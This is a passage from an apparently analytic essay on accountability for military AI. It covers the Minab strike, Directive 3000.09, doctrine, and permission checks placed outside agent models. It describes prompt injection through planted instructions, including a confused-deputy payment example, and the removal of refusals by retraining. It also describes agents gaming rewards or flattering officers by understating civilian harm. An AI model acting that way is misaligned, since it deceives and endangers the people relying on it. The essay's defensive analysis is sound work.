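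This changes the commander's position more than the phrase "own the risk" suggests. A captain answers alone for what 150 agents do, whereas 150 soldiers would each also answer for their own actions. If owning the risk means punishing the captain for any harm, however careful the captain was, then captains become crumple zones, and sensible ones will refuse to use agents. If it means punishing only carelessness, no one can be punished for some harms, and the smaller version of Matthias's gap remains.

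The Navy's treatment of the Fitzgerald's captain suggests a possible compromise. A commander could lose command over anything serious an agent does, while criminal guilt would still require proof that the commander knew or should have known.

A soldier's refusal is harder to replace. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, but they cannot defend a crime by citing an order that anyone of ordinary sense would have known was unlawful. A commander who wants to shell a refugee camp therefore needs a series of people to risk prison by going along with it.

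Nichols thinks that agents have the discretion this requires. He reads NSPM-11's phrase about systems that respect the chain of command as implying that they can choose whether to follow a rule, as subordinates can and tools cannot. AI models do refuse some requests, but a company trained them to, and whoever controls a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can train the refusals away. Nichols wants units to have that control, and he has held off running a newer Chinese model because of the refusals that vendors build in. Refusals that a commander can remove offer no protection against that commander. If only the supplier can change them, the supplier has a say in which orders the force can carry out, which NSPM-11 is meant to prevent.

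Nichols's dogs may be a better comparison for his agents than his soldiers are. Nobody court-martials a dog or expects it to object to an order, and its handler answers for it. But a handler usually works with one dog and stays close to it, while Nichols runs dozens of agents and sometimes can't be reached.

### What the June memorandum makes commanders answer for

Section 2(d) of NSPM-11, headed "Accountability", ends by stating that commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". How far this settles who is responsible depends on what "these obligations" are.

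In the text that the White House published, the only rules that the accountability sentence could refer to are in the two sentences before it. One forbids the national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The other requires their use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and the privacy of American citizens. A missile that hits the wrong building abroad breaches neither rule. The end of the accountability sentence supports this narrow reading, since it calls for accountability to keep pace with AI and with rules on "the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens".

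Reading the sentence to cover targeting is a stretch. The word "laws" in section 2(d) might include the law of war, but the passage goes on to specify laws and regulations that safeguard Americans' privacy. Section 2(c) is a stronger basis because it requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable laws, which must include the law of war. However, it places that duty on the "national security enterprise" as a whole and does not mention commanders. Under section 7(c), the memorandum gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a victim could not sue under either section.

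Commentators have mostly read it broadly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment, takes it to make commanders responsible for ensuring that AI is "used appropriately". In a separate assessment in the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, writes that it places accountability with those who already hold authority. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* gives a similar reading, in which commanders answer for how AI is used under their authority.

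Small Wars Journal follows the text more closely, listing censorship, bias and surveillance before describing commanders as "personally accountable for these obligations". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) could support either interpretation, because it calls accountability a "central pillar" of AI adoption but repeats the phrase "these obligations" just after a paragraph on civil liberties.

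The narrow reading fits the words better, and commanders are still responsible for targeting under other rules. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April that holds commanders responsible for effects and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Under the narrow reading, however, the demand that accountability keep up with AI would apply to an American's emails but not to an air strike.

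### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has said little about its investigation, so most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published.

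The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The site kept its military label, and Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East, entered it with the other potential targets into Maven, Palantir's targeting software. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

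Officials told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, which has already caught some anomalies.

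The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this shows that a machine chose to attack a school. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that humans keep final authority over what to strike and when.

Avoiding the Minab strike did not require anyone to predict how a learning machine would behave, because a person looking at recent images could have seen a playground. Minab therefore isn't a case of the responsibility gap as Matthias described it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is more useful here. According to the officials, some of the people who answered for the target list misunderstood what the software did. The people best placed to understand it worked for Palantir, including some inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, but the company did not regard bad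 intelligence as its responsibility. Perhaps no one met both halves of the condition.

Elish's warning applies too. "Overreliance on AI" describes a mistake by staff officers, although it sounds like a finding about a machine. These officers were not the people who set the pace of the war or kept the databases separate, so an inquiry that examined only the officers would miss much of what went wrong.

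### Who investigates

Admiral Cooper ordered the investigation into a strike that his own command had carried out. He told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. By September, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Secretary Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the elections, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

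A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not start until it declared the investigation finished.

Even a published report might not say who was at fault. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, the Army investigated and recommended no discipline. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* quotes an official explaining that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. Separating the two could be reasonable, because witnesses may speak more freely when nobody is building a case against them, but someone then has to open the second investigation.

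Investigators outside the Pentagon have been harsher. In a non-binding report in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

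The United States has treated such errors as less than crimes. After a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none because it judged the attack unintentional. If it handles Minab the same way, a finding that someone "should have known" will mainly affect that person's career.

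### The missing reviewers

The Pentagon used to employ people whose job was to check whether a target might be a school. It expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Reviews by civilian-harm teams were optional but had become routine, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said none of the teams reviewed Minab. They blamed staff cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

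Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to Admiral Cooper, as reported by The Intercept (2026). The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) states that the centre, which supports the commands' teams, shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by that September. Some of those people had built a layer for Maven that showed commanders the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that cut the time staff needed to validate civilian information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, according to the same report. So the Pentagon was spreading Maven through the force while it lost many of the people who were teaching units to use it to avoid harming civilians.

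Commanders had warned against this. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* describes a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered them a choice of a 65 per cent staff cut, a small office in Washington or abolition. Nine commanders chose the mildest cut, and two rejected all the options. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its civilian-harm staff and predicted in a memo "an increased risk of target misidentification" if it lost them. General Erik Kurilla, its commander at the time, had left before the Minab strike, so Cooper had to answer for an operation carried out without the staff his headquarters had asked to keep.

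The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that Hegseth had announced no decision on the programme as of April, but parts of the department had ended funding, stopped holding oversight meetings and lost or reassigned staff. The watchdog warned that the Pentagon might be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. It recommended a plan to fix this, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed.

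At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders that they were breaking the law. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption to the civilian harm reduction programme came from restructuring. ProPublica has since reported that the Pentagon may partly revive the programme.

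## Written rules: weapons policy and targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's rules on weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Like the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm, these rules need officials to apply them. The directive governs which weapons the military may develop and field, while doctrine guides commanders and their staffs in using them.

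In NSPM-11, the White House set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed on 3 September this year. Section 3(a) of the memorandum also requires a yearly review. By early December there appeared to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update or announced a delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but that notice could stay private. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version.

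### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when a full crew is supervising it.

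A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, rank them, and time the shot, as long as a person decides which to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific target group, but all tanks of a certain model cannot.

Under the directive, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them. These count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into a busy strait with no particular ship in mind.

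The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It would therefore not apply to the agents that Army Cyber Command has sought for attacking enemy networks. Presumably, it would also not apply to Agent Network, which prepares options for strikes but does not carry them out.

### Judgment and control

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no single level suits every weapon and situation. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may require very little human judgment at the moment of firing, while a drone that hunts for people in a city requires much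 more.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Yet the directive defines weapons that can engage targets with no further intervention and allows them, subject to review. The phrase "human in the loop" was not in the policy before the 2023 revision, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out at the time, and the revision did not add it.

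Many campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control" instead. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Governments have not agreed on a definition of meaningful control, but its supporters usually want a person to understand each attack and be able to prevent it. Under the American standard, people can exercise judgment much earlier, when they decide how, where and why to use the weapon.

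The two standards give different results for the loitering munition that loses its link. A commander who studied the area and accepted that the munition might search alone has exercised judgment, perhaps an appropriate amount, but nobody controls the munition after the enemy jams it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the launcher and chose to fire, but had little information on which to base a judgment. That crew would have satisfied a rule that required only control, which is why the control standard depends so heavily on the word "meaningful".

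The directive sets firmer limits on time and place. A weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. This rule would stop the munition at minute 40 or at the edge of its search area, but not necessarily when the link failed, unless the commander had made a working link one of the conditions.

### Who has to approve a weapon

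Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, joins them for the second. All the officials at each stage must agree.

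| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the displays, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy interference |
| Correcting faults | The design limits failures and their consequences | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
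| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

These officials don't command troops, but their decision binds the commanders who do. Combatant commanders may use an autonomous weapon only as approved, and must get senior review before modifying it for a use that requires one. A staff office would normally have to persuade a commander to accept such limits or ask the Secretary to impose them, but the deputy secretary has already imposed these by signing a directive that applies to the combatant commands as well as the services.

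An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so that they differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This test is hard to apply to AI. A supplier might replace the model that recognises vehicles every few months, and each new model could be slightly better overall but misread one type of ambulance. The service that owns the weapon has to decide whether to send the weapon back for review. A working group of lawyers, testers and other staff can advise only when asked.

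Semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons target equipment such as missiles, not people. The rules on testing and human judgment still apply to all of these weapons. The Patriot missile system, which was involved in the best-documented American case of automation killing friendly forces, would probably be exempt in its automatic mode.

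Drone defences would often qualify too, so the ordinary reviews matter more for them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that requires lawyers to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of getting the information they need. The memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review unless something material has changed, and directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. There is a good case for this, since a base with no defence against drones is also dangerous, but it leaves less time for the reviews that have to make up for the missing one.

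In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* now requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days and give a rationale, so a weapon could be in use for a month before Congress hears about the waiver. Outsiders know even less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Without that information, it is hard to tell how demanding the review is or whether more than a few weapons have faced it. Congress should be better placed to judge, because the Pentagon must send it an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

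Hegseth's barrier-removal team might also be able to waive the review, since it can waive requirements that slow AI down if no statute sets them, and the directive is not a statute. But the directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and it is unclear whether the team could override that.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the review process into law. The bill would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but it supports autonomous weapons more broadly and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

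Rules in a statute are harder to waive but also harder to correct. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date six months after officials wrote it. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the last revision, was fairly relaxed about the next one because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force. It may be sensible to put the human role and the duty to review weapons in law, and leave the detailed tests to a directive that the Pentagon can revise each year.

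### How much software the rules should cover

The directive was written with weapons such as missiles and drones in mind. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside one munition or is software directing many. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan more cautiously proposes keeping the present categories and explaining how they apply to difficult cases and newer AI.

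A single attack drone is the easiest case to classify. It is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a truck that an operator picked on a screen, and autonomous if it finds a truck by itself and attacks it. Bondar and Mande's definition would not change either classification.

Problems arise when a drone is capable of more than its owners allow. Tan's example is the Altius, made by the American firm Anduril. The drone can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if nobody intends any of its modes to be autonomous. The drone's classification could therefore depend on how its owners plan to use a setting it already has, and those plans can change quickly in a war.

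Tan also imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The answer should depend on whether the drones can tell those tanks from others. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If another drone has followed them the whole time, the swarm can still identify the tanks the operator chose. If the swarm will attack any tank of the right model within the circle, it is choosing from a type of target, and the directive's definition of "specific target group" already excludes types. The swarm is then acting as an autonomous weapon, however it is officially classified. An update to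 the directive could usefully include this example.

Suppose a program directs 200 drones. If officers approve 50 targets and the program only decides which drone goes where, people have selected the targets. But if the program picks the targets from video feeds, no operator has selected them, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Each drone may still look semi-autonomous, because it attacks only what the program tells it to.

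Under the present wording, the program and the drones together are an autonomous weapon system. The directive takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. But different offices may buy the program and the drones. If one office buys the drones as semi-autonomous munitions and another buys the program as command software, neither would see a reason to ask for senior review. Bondar and Mande are right that the definition should name the software, even if a careful reader could already work out that it is covered.

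Militaries are under considerable pressure to use such programs. Bondar and Mande write that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people. A force that wants to fly thousands of drones at once will need software to do most of the work those people do, whoever owns it.

Other tools only rank options and leave the decision to people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe one that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks how to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby, and the tool suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. Officers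 and a military lawyer then decide whether to accept the greater risk to civilians.

People make every decision in this example, so the tool is not an autonomous weapon under the directive or under Bondar and Mande's proposed definition. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description is much broader than their definition and would include the ranking tool, and perhaps an agent that orders fuel for bombers.

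| Case | 2023 directive | Bondar and Mande's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks its own target | Covered as autonomous | Covered |
| A program that picks targets and sends drones to them | Probably covered, if officials treat the program and drones as one system | Clearly covered |
| A tool that ranks targets for a person | Not covered | Not covered, though their broader description would include it |

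Ranking tools need rules. The people who approved the target at Minab worked from a list they had put together with software that some of them misunderstood. But not every such tool should be sent to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, because Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 custom agents, and many could influence an operation in some small way.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a better approach, with separate requirements for decision-support tools, including a named person accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the tool, records of how it reached its recommendations, and careful human review of every target it generates. Reviewing every target is feasible. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, roughly the number that American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran, would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Rosen and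 Anderson-Samways want a review at each stage of the targeting cycle, which would multiply the hours, but a headquarters that can organise 1,000 strikes could easily manage at least one proper check of each target.

The House Armed Services Committee has moved in the same direction. Its version of the defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that human planning has built-in checks because it involves many specialists, and that an AI tool's reasoning is much harder to inspect. The bill's wording would still need narrowing, since a weather forecast can materially influence an air strike. It could, for example, cover only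 tools that name, rank or remove targets, or that estimate the harm from striking them.

### What doctrine adds

Even a perfect weapons policy would leave most of a commander's questions open, such as which headquarters should use an approved drone, how staff should check its targets, and what to do when two units want to send drones into the same valley. Doctrine on these questions is authoritative, but commanders apply it with judgment and may depart from it when circumstances demand. The directive relies heavily on doctrine, because a weapon cannot go into service until doctrine exists that helps commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limits.

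In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the services use to choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report, carried by The Straits Times, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that adversaries' progress and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

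These passages are a forecast and do not authorise anyone to field a weapon. A new autonomous weapon would still have to go through the directive's review unless it was exempt or had a waiver. The kind of action the AI initiates also matters. An agent could initiate turning a satellite towards a suspicious convoy or firing at it, and doctrine that puts both under "human monitoring" gives a commander little help in deciding which to allow.

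Forecasts in doctrine can still have consequences, because officers study doctrine in staff colleges, and planners who expect AI to start actions by itself may ask for equipment that can do so. A Joint Staff spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* called the revisions significant and said they came from several years of work, including exercises and wargames. In the same article, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the doctrine's forecast can both be true if the official was talking only about the present.

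The document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation does not replace human thinking. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions pose serious moral and legal dilemmas and require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. The update to Directive 3000.09 was an obvious place to put these guidelines, but it has been delayed or has gone unannounced since September, so nobody outside the Pentagon can find the rules that the doctrine refers to.

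More AI could also make targeting safer. The doctrine describes software that would compare data from several sources to check whether a target matches its database entry. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. Such a check might have found the playground at Minab. Few people could object to this AI-initiated action, because it would only lead a person to look at the target again.

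### Whether an agent can follow a commander's intent

Western armies already have a doctrine for subordinates who must act without asking. Under mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander explains what a unit should achieve and why, and leaves the unit to work out how. This explanation is called the commander's intent. Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge so that a brigade can cross the river by dawn. If the enemy blows up the bridge, a good captain looks for another place to cross, because the brigade still needs to reach the other side.

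This looks like a promising way to direct AI agents, which also choose their own steps towards a goal, and it would suit Nichols's view of agents as subordinates. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) objected that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one could probably infer from a paragraph of plain English that the brigade needs another crossing, but it is harder to determine whether an agent can be trusted with intent.

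A commander might tell an agent that controls six reconnaissance drones to watch the northern road so that a convoy can leave safely at dawn. If the convoy's commander switches to the southern road during the night, an agent that follows the literal task keeps watching a road the convoy won't use, while one that follows the intent moves its drones south. Moving them seems better unless a neighbouring unit was relying on the same drones to warn it of tanks from the north. A lieutenant might know this from a conversation after the briefing, but the agent would know only if someone had put it in the data.

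Suppose next that the drones are armed and find men with rifles beside the southern road. Attacking them might help protect the convoy, but the commander has approved only reconnaissance. Knowing the commander's intent does not authorize an agent to use every means of achieving it, and a human subordinate would still be bound by the rules of engagement. An agent that is good at working out what its commander wants may be more dangerous without firm limits, since it will find more ways to achieve that goal.

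An agent may also learn to pursue something slightly different from the intent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several forms of this that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. A targeting tool whose trainers reward confirmed hits might learn to favour minor targets that are easy to confirm. One that has learned to give answers its users like might give too low an estimate of civilian deaths to an officer who clearly wants to strike. People do these things too, but a commander who has worked with a captain for a year has some idea of the captain's weaknesses.

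Mission command therefore seems workable for agents in a limited form. The commander can state the purpose and let the agent choose among means that someone has already approved. For example, the agent might be allowed to move drones between roads, but it would have to alert any unit that loses coverage. It would not be allowed to open fire, however well that served the purpose.

Annett and Giordano have since proposed translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights in the software before the operation, so that it shapes every decision the system makes. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they argue that a person who approves only the final strike intervenes too late, because algorithms have by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and that approving every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

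One proposal describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, like bass and treble in music. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the mission's aim and the limits set by policy. High frequencies stand for rapid reactions to events. If A(f) is the agent's activity at frequency f and W(f) is the weight that command gives it, then on the simplest reading the resulting behaviour is S(f) = W(f) × A(f). A weight of 1 leaves that activity unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 cuts it to a fifth. Commanders could preserve the steady aims and turn the quick reactions up or down as conditions changed.

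How fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A drone that swerves to avoid a missile and a drone that switches to a new target are both reacting quickly, but only the second may kill someone nobody meant to attack. A weight that suppresses fast changes would suppress both. A patrol that drifts a little closer to a town each hour is changing slowly, so a filter that protects slow changes would let it pass. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to depend on context, which could solve the problem. But then the rules about context would mostly determine which changes are suppressed, and somebody would still have to write those rules.

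Their earlier, more cautious model from 2025 required immediate human approval for choosing and engaging targets, field supervisors who could override the system, and an archive of every decision. The newer article puts more weight on design and calibration. The two approaches can be combined. Encoding limits early would improve the options that reach a commander, and human approval at the end would catch some cases the designers had not imagined.

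Encoding rules early also shifts authority towards whoever translates them into software. A general may order a unit to take "every reasonable precaution" to protect civilians, but a program needs a figure for how much risk is acceptable. If an engineer chooses that figure and the general never sees it, the software reflects the engineer's intent. The general should at least have to approve the important figures, preferably after seeing how the system behaves with them in some realistic cases.

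### Why written rules need help

A directive affects a missile only when someone builds its requirements into the missile. Engineers can turn some rules into code fairly directly, such as "Stay inside this area," which becomes a check of the weapon's position against a boundary. Before they can implement "Exercise appropriate judgment," someone has to decide what the operator should see and how long the system should wait.

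When an agent is based on a language model, a programmer can paste the whole directive into its instructions, and the agent may well follow it most of the time. But the model processes the directive as text, just as it does intercepted messages, web pages and other inputs. As Oktenli warns, an adversary who can shape those inputs may override the model's restraint.

People do not always follow written guidance either. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously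 after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

These principles come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive, but the findings matter for Directive 3000.09 because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The office that helps teach people about the principles had permission to hire ten staff in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

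Testing faces a similar problem. The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for overseeing standards for realistic tests. The Senate bill would give that office more work, but Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Even if the directive stays the same, the Pentagon could know much less about whether its weapons comply with it.

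The directive applies to the Pentagon's own offices, services, commands and agencies, not to the companies that make the weapons. A supplier can therefore send out an update that changes how a drone recognises its targets without breaking the directive. The service that owns the drone has to notice the change, decide how serious it is and test the new version. Unless the contract requires the company to announce its updates, the service may not know it has a new version to test.

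## Technical enforcement: permission checks outside the AI model

An agent that has Directive 3000.09 in its instructions can still break it. An enforcement layer, which is software or hardware outside the AI model, can stop this by permitting or blocking the model's actions according to the authority someone has granted. The model can propose any action, but the proposal has no effect until it passes the layer. Similarly, a bank clerk can enter a large transfer, but the bank's computer won't send it without a manager's approval.

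### From proposal to action

Suppose an agent that handles supplies for a brigade proposes to send 20,000 litres of fuel to a forward base. An enforcement layer would deal with this in four steps:

1. It identifies the action. The layer intercepts the command before it reaches the fuel depot's software, and records which agent wants to do what, and to what.
2. It looks up the authority. Some officer must have delegated this kind of action to this agent, within limits on quantity, place and time, and the delegation must still be in force.
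3. It weighs what the action touches. The same 20,000 litres may be surplus at one depot and a field hospital's reserve at another.
4. It picks an outcome. In Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute, there are four: let the agent act, hold the action, refer it to a person, or abort it.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for businesses that checks an agent's commands outside the AI model. It reduces each command to a subject, an action and a resource, compares these with a set of rules, and enforces the result. An agent can't get past the check with a persuasive explanation, because the prototype reads the structured command and not the model's prose. It refuses any command that no rule permits, and any command for which the check crashes or times out.

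In early measurements on a single machine, each permission check took less than a hundredth of a second. An agent that makes 200 decisions a minute would need less than two seconds of checking per minute, which is less time than a person needs to review one decision. Sending checks over a battlefield radio link would take longer, so a drone would probably need to run them on board.

### Why the check sits outside the model

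Oktenli wants the binding permission check outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware the agent does not control, because an enemy who can influence what a model reads can often change what it treats as permitted. Developers train models to resist such manipulation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, accept that this training helps, but point out that it only makes the model less likely to break its rules, and an attacker can keep trying. If a planted instruction works 2 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, an enemy who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A check outside the model with a rule against the action would block all 100 attempts.

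A layer of permission checks is much weaker against actions that the rules allow but that happen for a bad reason. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent, which has a valid credential, and the payment goes through. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own authority. A supply agent that reads captured documents or enemy web pages could be tricked in the same way.

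The location of a permission check affects what information it has and how easily an agent can bypass it. A check next to the model can take into account that the task was only to summarise invoices, but an agent that finds another route to the payment system may bypass it. A check inside the payment system is very hard to bypass, but it may have no information beyond the fact that a valid account has requested a payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points along the way. For a weapon, that might mean one check beside the planning software and another in the circuit that releases the munition.

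Besides tying an agent's freedom to the stakes, Oktenli wants it to shrink when the agent's inputs become less trustworthy. Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to the Pentagon's agency DARPA, gives a formula for this:

A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

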